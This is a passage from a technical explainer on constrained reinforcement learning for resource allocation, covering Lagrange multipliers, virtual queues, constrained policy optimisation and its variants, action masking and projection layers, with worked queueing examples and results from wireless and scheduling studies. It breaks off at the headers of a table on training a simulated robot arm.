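Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the costs then meet their limits with probability one over an infinitely long run, and that the return is within κB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a cost exceeds or falls below its limit in any step. The theorem assumes that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run costs. A short block on a busy server would give a biased estimate, because its delays depend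 on the backlog from the previous block.

State augmentation also helps when the load changes. Suppose the spare capacity in the two-user example drops from 4 units to 3. With a fixed coefficient of 3.59, the light user's delay rises to 0.80 seconds and stays there. If the multiplier keeps updating, it reaches 8.8 after ten updates, and the delay falls to 0.65 seconds and continues back toward 0.6.

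### Results in wireless networks

*State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2022) applies the method to transmitters that interfere with one another. The agent sets each transmitter's power to maximise the total data rate, subject to a minimum average rate of 0.6 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth for every user. Each user has a separate multiplier. The policy is a graph neural network that treats users as nodes and interference as connections, so it can run on wireless networks of different sizes.

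In one simulated network with 50 users, the trained policy met the minimum rate for all of them, but with a lower average rate. A hand-written scheduling rule, an earlier learning method and sending at full power all left some users below the minimum. The test favoured the policy because it was trained and evaluated on the same network. On networks not used in training, the policy still raised the lowest rates considerably, with a slightly lower average.

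For one user, the multiplier rose and the transmitter sent at full power while the average rate so far was below 0.6. Once the average was high enough, the transmitter switched on and off, which limited interference for its neighbours. In runs of 500 steps, freezing the multipliers after 100 or 300 steps left more users below the minimum.

The theoretical guarantee is weak at these settings. For c constraints, the bound on the loss of total rate is cκG²/2, where κ is the step size and G is the largest possible excess or shortfall. A user who receives nothing falls short by 0.6, so G is at least 0.6. With 50 users and the reported step size of 20, the bound is at least 180, or 3.6 per user, which is six times the required minimum. The case for the method in this setting therefore depends on the simulations.

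A smaller step size tightens the bound but lengthens the period before the limits hold. Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, express the trade-off in one formula. The value of D at the average of the first K multipliers exceeds its minimum by at most

κS²/2 + R²/(2κK)

where S measures the size of the violations and R is the distance between the starting multipliers and the right ones. Reducing κ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The second term also shrinks if the multipliers start closer to their final values.

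Uslu and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to predict good starting multipliers. Its input is the rate each user would get if everyone sent at full power, since users with low rates in that case tend to need large multipliers. The training targets are average multipliers from earlier runs. Uslu and colleagues also train the policy on multipliers that occur in such runs, rather than on multipliers drawn uniformly at random.

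They tested this on simulated networks of 100 users with a minimum rate of 1 bit per second per hertz. The worst-off users came within 5% to 10% of the minimum in roughly half the time it took with multipliers that started at zero. Speed matters because users move and channels change, so a method that settles too slowly may never catch up. The policy also worked on networks of up to 400 users at the same density.

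The multipliers still needed updating after a good start. Uslu and colleagues took three fixed policies from the same run, one using the best multipliers found, one using the average multipliers and one using each transmitter's average power. All three met the minimum for fewer users than the policy with continued updates. In one network, two neighbouring transmitters took turns, so each receiver got a high rate half of the time. If both had sent constantly at their average power, they would always have interfered with each other.

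### Multipliers and virtual queues

Network engineers know a similar device from Michael Neely's drift-plus-penalty method, a standard technique for controlling queueing networks. For each long-run constraint, the controller keeps a virtual queue, a counter Q that grows by the excess y in each time slot and shrinks when there is slack:

Q ← max(0, Q + y)

In every slot, the controller picks the action that minimises V × cost + Q × y, where V is a constant the designer chooses. If Q stays bounded, the average excess goes to zero, by the same argument as for the multiplier.

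Dividing the expression by V gives the cost plus (Q/V) × y, so Q/V acts as the multiplier and 1/V as the step size. The step size of 5 in the two-user example corresponds to V = 0.2. In that example, the virtual queue holds 0.4 seconds of accumulated excess delay after one update and settles at 0.72 seconds. A larger V brings the cost closer to its optimum, but the queue must grow longer before the limits hold. This is the trade-off in the formula of Uslu and colleagues.

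Drift-plus-penalty chooses each action based only on its effects in the current slot, which requires knowing how each possible action would change the cost and the excess in that slot. It needs no training and no forecast of future demand. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from experience and accounts for later consequences, such as a long job that will block a server for the next ten seconds.

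Yu and colleagues use a counter of this kind to improve the theory for long-run averages. The multiplier makes proofs difficult because every update to it changes the reward, and therefore the value of every state the algorithm has estimated so far. Yu and colleagues instead add the cumulative violation z to the state and keep the reward function fixed. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z and z′ are the cumulative violation before and after the step.

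These extra terms cancel over a run, as in potential-based shaping, leaving the total reward minus the value of Φ at the final violation. The final potential is not zero here, so the optimal policy does change. In effect, the agent receives a penalty for the total violation at the end of the run, spread over the steps that caused it.

Φ is zero for negative z, quadratic from zero up to a width W, and linear above W. Between 0 and W, the penalty on a further unit of violation is Λz/W, which grows in proportion to the accumulated excess, as a multiplier does. Above W, it stays at Λ. Unlike a multiplier or a virtual queue, z can fall below zero, so the agent can build up credit by staying within the limit and use it later.

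With this design, Yu and colleagues prove that both the total violation and the total reward lost over T steps grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per step therefore falls as 1/√T, so training for a hundred times as many steps reduces it tenfold. Earlier efficient algorithms for this class of problems had bounds of T^(2/3) or worse.

The result applies to problems small enough to list every state and action, with known reward and cost functions. The algorithm is efficient only in the sense that its running time doesn't grow exponentially. It needs on the order of S²A·T^(5/2) operations for S states, A actions and T steps, or about 10²⁰ for 100 states, 10 actions and a million steps, which is far too many for a cluster scheduler. The proof also does not extend to neural networks.

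### Limits that cannot all be met

All these guarantees assume that some policy meets every limit with slack. Uslu and colleagues show that if a policy meets every limit with at least ξ to spare, the sum of the right multipliers is at most the difference between the best permissible return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. In the two-user example, giving each user 2 units of spare capacity leaves 0.1 seconds to spare and keeps 5 requests in the system, compared with 4.46 under the best permissible policy. The multiplier is therefore at most 0.54/0.1 = 5.4, and its actual value is 3.59.

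As the slack disappears, the bound goes to infinity, and so does the multiplier. With 2 units of spare capacity, the right multiplier is already 224. With 1.6 units, the light user would wait 0.625 seconds even if it got all of them, so the limit cannot be met. Every update then adds at least 0.125 to the multiplier, which never stops growing.

| Multiplier, with 1.6 spare units | Light user's delay | Heavy user's delay |
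| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.50 s | 0.83 s |
| 100 | 0.81 s | 2.7 s |
| 1,000 | 0.68 s | 7.2 s |

The agent gives up more and more of the heavy user's service for smaller and smaller gains, and eventually starves nine tenths of the traffic. With a step size of 5, the multiplier takes about 1,700 updates to reach 1,000. If the spare capacity then returns to 4 units, the multiplier takes more than 600 updates to fall back to 10, during which the heavy user waits longer than is necessary to meet the limit. Control engineers call this integrator windup.

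A ceiling on the multiplier prevents it. The general form of RCPO includes one, and the maximum slope Λ has the same effect in the method of Yu and colleagues. Once the multiplier reaches the ceiling, it works like a fixed penalty, so the designer again has to decide how to weigh one user's delay against another's. With a ceiling of 100, the heavy user's delay in the table would stop at 2.7 seconds. The operator can also identify a limit the system can't meet, because its multiplier stays at the ceiling.

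## How does constrained policy optimisation keep each update within the limits?

A learned multiplier rises only after the measured cost exceeds its limit, so an agent can spend much of its training outside the limits. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead predicts how changes to the policy will affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit. Each change must be small, because the predictions are reliable only near the current policy. An update can still push the cost over the limit, and the theoretical bound on the excess is very loose.

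### One update, step by step

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted a method that respects the limits throughout training, not only at the end. At each update, the agent first runs its current policy π_k and records the rewards and costs. From these records, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much the return rises if the agent takes that action in a given state instead of following its usual mix of actions. The cost advantage, A_C, makes the same comparison for the cost. The predicted cost of a new policy π is

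J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where the states s come from the current policy and the actions a from the new one. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, predictions of this kind have the correct value and slope at the current policy. They become less accurate further away, because a new policy leads to different states. For example, a scheduler that moves capacity from one user to another will soon face different queues.

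CPO therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to an average of at most a small number δ over the visited states. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a policy that chooses between two jobs with equal probability can move to about 57% for one of them. The REINFORCE update in the earlier three-job example, from 50% to 62%, would be too large.

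Searching the trust region directly is impractical for a large neural network, so CPO uses straight-line models of reward and cost. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the update solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of the predicted reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix H describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters. With one limit, the solution is

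x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ

where ν is a multiplier on the cost and λ sets the length of the step. CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, so past violations do not build up in it. The algorithm then shortens the step if necessary, until the estimates from the recorded data satisfy both conditions.

If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by too much, no change within the trust region can bring the predicted cost back to the limit. CPO then leaves the reward out of the update and takes the longest allowed step in the direction that reduces the cost fastest.

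In the two-user example, the only parameter is the light user's share of the 4 spare units. Suppose it can change by at most 0.25 units per update, and training starts from the split with the lowest total latency. The limit on the light user's average delay is again 0.6 seconds.

| Update | Type of step | Light user's spare capacity | Light user's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1.00 | 1.000 s |
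| 1 | Recovery | 1.25 | 0.800 s |
| 2 | Recovery | 1.50 | 0.667 s |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1.65 | 0.606 s |
| 4 | Ordinary | 1.67 | 0.600 s |

In the third update, the straight-line model predicts a delay of exactly 0.6 seconds. The true delay is slightly longer because each extra unit of capacity reduces the delay less than the one before. The multiplier ν is 2.2 in the third update and 3.4 in the fourth, then settles at the 3.59 seen earlier. With one parameter, ν is the ratio of the reward slope to the delay slope. At the limit, giving the light user more capacity lowers the reward at a rate of 1.29 per unit and the delay at a rate of 0.36 seconds per unit, and 1.29/0.36 = 3.59.

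Recovery steps are dangerous if no policy can meet the limit. With only 1.6 spare units, four recovery steps leave the heavy user with 0.2 units and a delay of 5 seconds. A fifth would give the light user more than the 1.6 units available. A learned multiplier with the earlier step size of 5 would take hundreds of updates to do as much harm.

### How far can an update exceed the limit?

Achiam and colleagues prove that, if CPO solves the trust-region problem with the predicted cost exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

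J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the limit and ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400 times ε. The denominator is so small because a changed action can affect which states the agent visits for about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and costs accumulate over a similar period.

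A limit of 0.6 seconds per step corresponds to a discounted sum of 60. Even if ε is only 0.05, the allowance is 70, so the bound permits a sum of 130, or an average of 1.3 seconds per step. Reducing δ to 0.0001 would cut the factor multiplying ε to 140, but a policy choosing between two jobs could then raise the probability of choosing one of them only from 50% to 50.7%. With a discount factor of 0.999, which suits slow-moving queues better, the factor multiplying ε at δ = 0.01 is about 141,000.

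The bound describes the worst case, and ε shrinks as the steps get smaller, so actual violations can be far smaller than the bound. But the proof doesn't cover errors from linear approximations and limited data. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update guaranteed to respect the limit if the starting policy does, but they rejected it because its steps might be too small when the discount factor is close to 1.

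They recommend a safety margin instead, and in most of their experiments they constrained an upper estimate of the cost. In the two-user example, aiming for 0.55 seconds instead of 0.6 would raise the mean delay over all requests from 0.446 to 0.468 seconds.

The bound also applies only to discounted cost. For long-run averages, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) develops ACPO, a trust-region method with its own worst-case bound.

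The original 2017 experiments used simulated robots. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while a learned multiplier often overshot or undershot it. In one task, a fixed penalty coefficient of 1 led to massive violations, and a coefficient of 5 produced an agent that earned no reward. In the later Safety Gym tests, however, PPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method, did at least as well as CPO.

### Projection, first-order and barrier updates

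Three variants change how the update is calculated. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) argued that CPO's recovery step can slow progress. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best step for the reward within the trust region, without applying the cost limit. It then projects the whole policy, rather than a single allocation, by moving to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit.

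PCPO's projection can move the policy outside the trust region. In the two-user example, one PCPO update from the same starting split would give the light user 1.4 units and a delay of 0.71 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds under CPO. PCPO has the same bound as CPO when the current policy meets the limit; otherwise, the bound loosens as the violation grows.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two traffic tasks whose limits protect people from long waits. In one, the agent controlled traffic lights and earned reward for throughput, but no light was to stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In the other, it controlled some of the cars at a bottleneck, and human drivers were to spend at most 10 seconds at low speed. Compared with CPO, PCPO reduced violations by 85% in the first task and by a factor of 5.4 in the second.

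Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, counter that PCPO did not consistently outperform CPO. They also criticise the use of the matrix H, which has a row and a column for every network parameter. For DeepRM's small network of 89,000 parameters, H would have about 8 billion entries. CPO uses an approximation to avoid inverting H directly, but this adds errors.

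Their method, FOCOPS, first finds the best update among all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A − νA_C)/λ)

FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* with ordinary gradient steps. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and the other has −1 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the first action's new probability is 88% if ν is 0, 73% if ν is 1 and 50% if ν is 2. In practice, FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν a little after each round, much like a learned multiplier. It is simpler than CPO, but ν still depends on past violations and can overshoot.

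*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective of PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. For each limit d on a cost J_C, the objective includes an extra term, log(d − J_C)/t, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The number t sets how sharp the barrier is. With m limits, the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/t.

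| Barrier setting t | Light user's delay | Requests in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.488 s | 5.10 |
| 10 | 0.577 s | 4.55 |
| 100 | 0.597 s | 4.47 |

The best split within the limit has 4.46 requests in the system, so t = 100 is nearly optimal. But a sharp barrier is sensitive to measurement errors. Its effective penalty weight is 1/t divided by the remaining slack. Overestimating the delay by 0.002 seconds raises this weight from 3.7 to about 14 at t = 100, but only from 4.3 to 4.7 at t = 10.

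IPO handles several limits, and limits on plain averages, more easily than CPO. This matters for resource allocation because every user may have a separate limit. But IPO needs a policy that already meets the limits, because its logarithmic barrier is undefined outside them.

### Tests in networks and scheduling

*CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) applied barrier updates to a simulated base station. Every second, the agent divided 100 megabits per second among video, voice calls and a low-latency data service. The reward was total throughput, and the long-run limits capped the share of each service's demand that went unmet. Training first searched for a policy within the limits, then started with a small barrier parameter t and raised it gradually. A projection layer handled the limits that applied every second.

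The data service had 2% of the users and 98% of the traffic. The table shows how four methods divided the bandwidth on average.

| Method | Video | Voice | Low-latency data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to traffic | 2.3% | 0.1% | 97.6% |
| PPO, no limits | 21.6% | 11.7% | 66.7% |
| IPO, fixed t | 25.0% | 8.7% | 66.3% |
| CLARA | 26.5% | 7.2% | 66.3% |

CLARA met the long-run limits, while PPO and IPO with a fixed t clearly broke them. PPO earned slightly more reward than CLARA. It already gave a third of the bandwidth to the two small services, probably because dissatisfied users left the simulated network, which removed their traffic. The limits changed the average shares only modestly, so the timing of the allocations probably mattered too.

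*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison, testing eight algorithms on industrial planning problems such as scheduling chemical batches, maintaining compressors and switching power generators on and off. The main comparison covers eight problems, each with a limit of 25 on total constraint violation. For five of the methods, the table counts the problems on which the method stayed within the limit, those on which no other method had both a higher reward and lower violation, and those on which it ranked best over the widest range of weights between reward and violation.

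| Method | Met the budget | Not beaten on both measures | Ranked best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 1 | 3 | 1 |

TRPO-Lagrangian uses a trust region like CPO's but learns its multiplier, whereas CPO calculates the multiplier afresh at each update. This is the main difference between the two, and it gave CPO no visible advantage here. Both met the budget better than the two SAC methods, which learn from stored data and have no trust region. This is some evidence that the trust region matters more than how the multiplier is set, although the comparison covers only eight problems.

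No method solved the two batch-scheduling problems well, even by the lenient standard of a reward within 35% of the optimum and violations below 25. Ramanujam and colleagues explain that a small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks or make a piece of equipment unavailable. The cost then jumps, so its slope at the current policy is a poor predictor of how it will change. The effect may also appear many steps later.

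*Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presents a design that addresses the drawbacks of training on a live network. The paper simulates a base station that serves four users. The agent minimises transmission power while keeping each user's average delay, measured as queue length divided by arrival rate, within that user's own limit.

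CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need fresh data for every update, and a randomly initialised policy may break the limits while the agent collects it. Liu and colleagues' method, Fused-CPRO, combines the policy being trained with a policy from a related network and a hand-written rule that gives more power to users with longer delays. It learns how often to use each and reuses old data. They report substantially faster convergence than with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and other baselines. This supports starting from existing knowledge, but it doesn't show that CPO handles limits badly, because CPO had neither the extra policies nor the old data.

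### Single allocations and the cost estimate

CPO and its variants limit expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still produce allocations that exceed a server's capacity. Designers therefore enforce capacity separately. In *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026), vehicles send tasks to nearby servers, and the long-run limit applies to the number of tasks that succeed. The agent gives each task a weight, and the server divides its capacity in proportion to the weights, so the total allocation never exceeds capacity.

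The limit on expected cost is also only as reliable as the estimate of that cost. FOCOPS removes some of CPO's approximation errors but not the error from sampling. In tests by Ramanujam and colleagues, FOCOPS's costs at the end of training differed substantially from its costs in evaluation on three of the eight problems.

Light users are the hardest to protect in this respect because they generate the least data. In the two-user example, when the light user's mean delay is at its limit of 0.6 seconds, the standard deviation is also 0.6 seconds. If the delays were independent, 100 requests would give an estimate of the mean with a standard error of 0.06 seconds, a tenth of the limit. Reducing the error to 0.006 seconds would take 10,000 requests for a single update, or almost three hours at one request per second. Successive delays in a queue are correlated, so even more requests are needed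 in practice.

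## How can every allocation be made to fit the capacity before it is carried out?

Since a limit on expected cost doesn't bind single allocations, the designer has to add a step between the neural network's output and the server to make every allocation fit. A mask removes discrete choices that do not fit. An output layer can divide the capacity into shares that always add up to the total. A projection replaces any proposal with the nearest allocation that fits. All three work from the first training step, but only for limits that the system can check before it acts, which excludes limits on long-run averages. When a proposal exceeds capacity, the repair rule also determines which users get less.

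### Masking choices that do not fit

A policy for discrete choices usually ends in a softmax. The network gives each action i a score l_i, and the softmax turns it into a probability by dividing e^(l_i) by the sum of e^(l_j) over all actions j. Action masking replaces the score of every infeasible action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The infeasible actions then have practically zero probability, and the probabilities of the other actions rise in proportion so that they add up to 1.

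In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) work through an example with four equally likely actions, the third of which is infeasible. The agent picks the first action and gets a return of 1. The table shows the probabilities and the resulting change in each score for a step size of 1.

| Action | Probability, no mask | Change in score, no mask | Probability, mask | Change in score, mask |
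| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (chosen) | 25% | +0.75 | 33% | +0.67 |
| Second | 25% | −0.25 | 33% | −0.33 |
| Third (infeasible) | 25% | −0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Fourth | 25% | −0.25 | 33% | −0.33 |

The infeasible action's score does not change, since the agent never had that option. Huang and Ontañón prove that these updates are a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. But the update has to use the masked probabilities. When they sampled from the masked policy but computed the gradient without the mask, the policy changed much more at each update. On their largest map, training then took 49% of the available steps to solve the task, compared with 18% when the gradient included the mask.

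They also compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game where a worker collects resources. The agent first picks the map square of the unit to command, and usually only two squares are valid, so a random pick is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The table gives the average return at the end of training. The penalty column shows the best of four settings from 0 to −1 per invalid action.

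| Map | Masking | Best penalty | Trained with a mask, then run without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most agents trained with a negative penalty learned to avoid invalid picks but hardly ever collected anything. The last column matters because an agent trained with a mask still needs the mask when it is deployed.

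Resource allocation has the same problem of scale. If the agent in the two-user example picks a whole number of units from 0 to 14 for each user separately, 120 of the 225 combinations fit the capacity of 14. With ten users, only about one in 294,000 combinations fits, so an agent that learned from penalties alone would rarely produce a feasible allocation.

Mao and colleagues use a mask in Decima, their scheduler for data-processing clusters, to restrict the softmax to runnable stages. A stage is runnable if it still has a waiting task and all its preceding stages have finished. The agent picks one of these stages, then sets an upper limit on the number of worker processes for that stage's job. The limit must be higher than the job's current number, so every action places at least one more worker. The agent repeats this until no worker is free or no stage is runnable.

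This rule guarantees that the procedure ends, but it also prevents Decima from deliberately leaving workers idle while a stage is runnable. The earlier scheduler DeepRM learned to hold back long jobs in this way. A mask can also protect a user. If units can't be divided, masking every split that gives the light user fewer than 3 would rule out the 12–2 split, which minimises total latency. The best remaining split is 11–3, under which both users wait half a second.

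### Shares that always add up

When capacity is divisible, the softmax can produce the allocation itself. With a total capacity C and one score z_i per user, user i gets

c_i = C · e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The allocations add up to the capacity C whatever the scores are. In the two-user example, the 12–2 split corresponds to a difference of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 between the scores. If the capacity changes, the designer only has to change C. A plain softmax always allocates all the capacity, so a system that saves energy by leaving some idle needs an extra share for the unused part.

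The softmax gives one split per state, but many training methods need a policy that varies its choices at random. The Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter per user, and each user's average share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. With parameters of 12 and 2, the two users get 12 and 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1.26 units. In 24% of steps, the light user gets less than the 1 unit it needs to keep up with arrivals. Multiplying both parameters by ten keeps the averages and reduces the standard deviation to 0.41 units, but makes the agent explore less.

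Minimum shares prevent such dips. The system first gives each user their minimum and then divides only the rest. Here it could reserve 9 units for the heavy user and 1 for the light user, and let the agent split the remaining 4. Setting the minimums requires an estimate of each user's arrival rate.

Maximum shares are harder. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a modified softmax for them. The network produces a number y_k between 0 and 1 for each of n users, and user k gets the share

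(y_k + ε_k) / Σ (y_i + ε_i), with ε_k = m_k(n − 1)/(Σ m_i − 1) − 1

where m_k is the user's maximum share. For three users with maximum shares of 30%, 50% and 60%, the constants ε are 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The first user's share is highest when y is 1 for that user and 0 for the others, which gives 1.5/5 = 30%, as required. But that share can never fall below 0.5/6 = 8%, although no rule demands this, so the layer excludes some permissible allocations. It also requires every ε to be at least zero. Maximum shares of 20%, 90% and 90% would give the first user an ε of −0.6, and the method would not apply.

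### Allocating to one user after another

Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, satisfy any set of linear limits by allocating to one user at a time. For each user, their method, PASPO, solves two small optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest shares that still leave a feasible allocation for the remaining users. It then draws the share from a beta distribution rescaled to that range. A neural network sets the distribution's two parameters, which control its shape, using the state and the shares already fixed.

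Suppose there are three servers, where the second can take at most 70% of the work and the third at most 60%. If the first server gets 30%, the other two must take the remaining 70%. The second then needs at least 10%, because the third can't take more than 60%. If the second gets 50%, the third must get the remaining 20%.

The order of allocation creates a bias at the start of training. If an untrained policy draws each share uniformly from its range, the first of seven users gets 50% on average, the second 25%, and the last two only 1.6% each. The agent would then hardly ever try allocations that favour the last users. Winkel and colleagues correct this by drawing many allocations uniformly from the whole feasible set and fitting the starting parameters of the beta distributions to them. For seven users with no other limits, the first user's average share then starts near 1/7. The correction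 sets only the starting parameters, so training can still change them.

In a test where the total was the only limit, the agent learned more slowly without this correction and settled on a worse policy. With the correction, reversing the order of the users made no significant difference. PASPO's main drawback is the computation needed to solve a series of optimisation problems for every action. It also assumes that the limits stay the same from state to state, so it would not suit a cluster whose machines can fail.

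### The nearest allocation that fits

A projection lets the network propose anything and corrects the proposal afterwards. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, add a final layer to the policy that solves a quadratic problem. For a proposal p, it finds the allocation c that solves

minimise ½‖c − p‖² subject to Gc ≤ h and Ac = b

where G and h contain the upper and lower limits, and A and b contain any totals that the allocation must match exactly. If the agent in the two-user example proposes 12 units for the heavy user and 4 for the light user, the problem becomes

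minimise ½(c_1 − 12)² + ½(c_2 − 4)² subject to c_1 + c_2 ≤ 14 and c_1, c_2 ≥ 0

The proposal exceeds capacity by 2 units. The nearest feasible allocation takes 1 unit from each user, which leaves them with 11 and 3. Other repair rules divide the loss differently.

| Repair rule | Allocation (heavy, light) | Heavy user's delay | Light user's delay | Mean delay per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
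| Projection | 11, 3 | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
| Scaling both by 14/16 | 10.5, 3.5 | 0.67 s | 0.40 s | 0.64 s |
| Cutting only the light user | 12, 2 | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 0.40 s |
| Cutting only the heavy user | 10, 4 | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.93 s |

Scaling takes the same percentage from everyone, so the heavy user loses 1.5 units and the light user 0.5. Projection takes the same number of units from each, which is a quarter of the light user's proposed capacity but only a twelfth of the heavy user's. Here the two delays happen to be equal, but projection can also cut a light user off. A proposal of 20 and 2 would become 14 and 0, whereas scaling would still leave the light user 1.27 units. Including minimum shares among the limits prevents this.

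All of these rules leave a proposal unchanged if it already fits the capacity. A perfectly trained agent with a total-latency reward would therefore end up at the 12–2 split under any of them. The choice of rule matters during training, and later in unfamiliar situations where the agent still proposes more than the capacity.

Sometimes the designer doesn't know how an action affects the limited quantity. In data-centre cooling, for example, temperature depends on the control settings in a complicated way. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, first train a network on records of random actions. It estimates a vector g, which describes how strongly each part of the action changes the quantity in the next step. If the quantity is now at q and its limit is d, their safety layer corrects the proposal by

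c = p − λg, with λ = max(0, (q + gᵀp − d)/gᵀg)

For the capacity limit in the two-user example, g is (1, 1), q is 0 and d is 14. This gives λ = (16 − 14)/2 = 1 and the same allocation as before, 11 and 3.

The formula needs only a few arithmetic operations, but it assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. That suits the simulated tasks of Dalal and colleagues, where an object had to keep its distance from walls, and their agent broke no constraints during training. In resource allocation, several limits often apply at once. Suppose the heavy user may also have at most 10.5 units. Then λ is 1 for total capacity and 1.5 for this cap, and the safety layer corrects only for the limit with the larger λ. The users get 10.5 and 4 units, half a unit more than the capacity. Solving the full quadratic problem gives 10.5 and 3.5, which meets both limits.

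### Different proposals with the same reward

Projection makes learning harder because many proposals lead to the same allocation. A proposal of 13 and 5 becomes 11 and 3, just as 12 and 4 does, so both earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Its effect on training depends on where the designer places the projection.

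One option is to treat the projection as part of the environment. The agent then learns from its own proposals, and the critic, the network that predicts the return, must learn the projection's effect from data. An accurate critic would give the proposals 12 and 4 the same value as 13 and 5, because both project to the same allocation, so it would provide no gradient to guide the agent back towards the limit.

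The other option is to make the projection part of the policy and differentiate through it. As long as total capacity is the only binding constraint, raising the proposal for one of n users by 1 unit raises that user's allocation by 1 − 1/n and lowers each other user's by 1/n.

At the 11–3 split, the latency reward rises at a rate of 2.25 per extra unit for the heavy user and 0.25 per extra unit for the light user. Differentiating through the projection turns these rates into 0.5 × 2.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = +1 for the heavy user's proposal and −1 for the light user's. A step of size 1 therefore moves the proposal from 12 and 4 to 13 and 3. The projection turns this into 12 and 2, the split with the lowest total latency.

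If the agent applied the original slopes directly to its proposal, the proposal would become 14.25 and 4.25. The projection would again produce 12 and 2, but the proposal would now be 4.5 units over capacity instead of 2. More such steps would move it further over capacity.

Differentiation stops the drift but can't bring a proposal back, because raising both numbers equally doesn't change the allocation. In a corner, where several limits are active, the slope can be zero in every direction. For example, the proposal of 20 and 2 becomes 14 and 0, and so does every proposal close to it, so without some other signal the agent would keep giving the light user nothing.

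Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both placements. For some algorithms with random policies, including the standard method A2C, even the training updates are identical. The placement matters for deterministic policies trained by following the critic's slopes. In their experiments on control tasks such as balancing a drone, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy. One reason may be that a projection's zero slopes are exact, while a real critic is never perfectly accurate, so its estimates are not completely flat.

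A penalty on the distance between proposal and allocation gives the agent the missing signal. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common form, w‖p − c‖², where w is a fixed weight. The squared distance is 2 for the proposal of 12 and 4, and 8 for 13 and 5, so the agent now has a reason to prefer the first. The projection keeps the allocation within capacity for any w, so this penalty doesn't have to, unlike one that replaces a constraint. The penalty doesn't change the best allocation for a deterministic policy, which can avoid it by proposing that allocation directly. A policy whose proposals vary randomly may learn to stay slightly below the limit, where fewer of them incur the penalty.

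With such remedies, the version with the projection inside the policy matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

### Learning from the allocation that the system executed

Another remedy is to train the critic on the executed allocation instead of the proposal, so that its estimates refer to what the system did. But this training includes no infeasible allocations, so the critic's slopes at an infeasible proposal are unreliable. Bhatia and colleagues raise this objection to one of their own methods, which evaluates the slopes at the proposal. Differentiating through the projection avoids the problem because it uses the critic's slopes at the executed allocation.

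Updating the policy with the executed actions instead of the proposed ones is riskier. Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The table shows how long each took to reach an average reward of 700.

| Actions executed | Actions used to update the policy | Episodes needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
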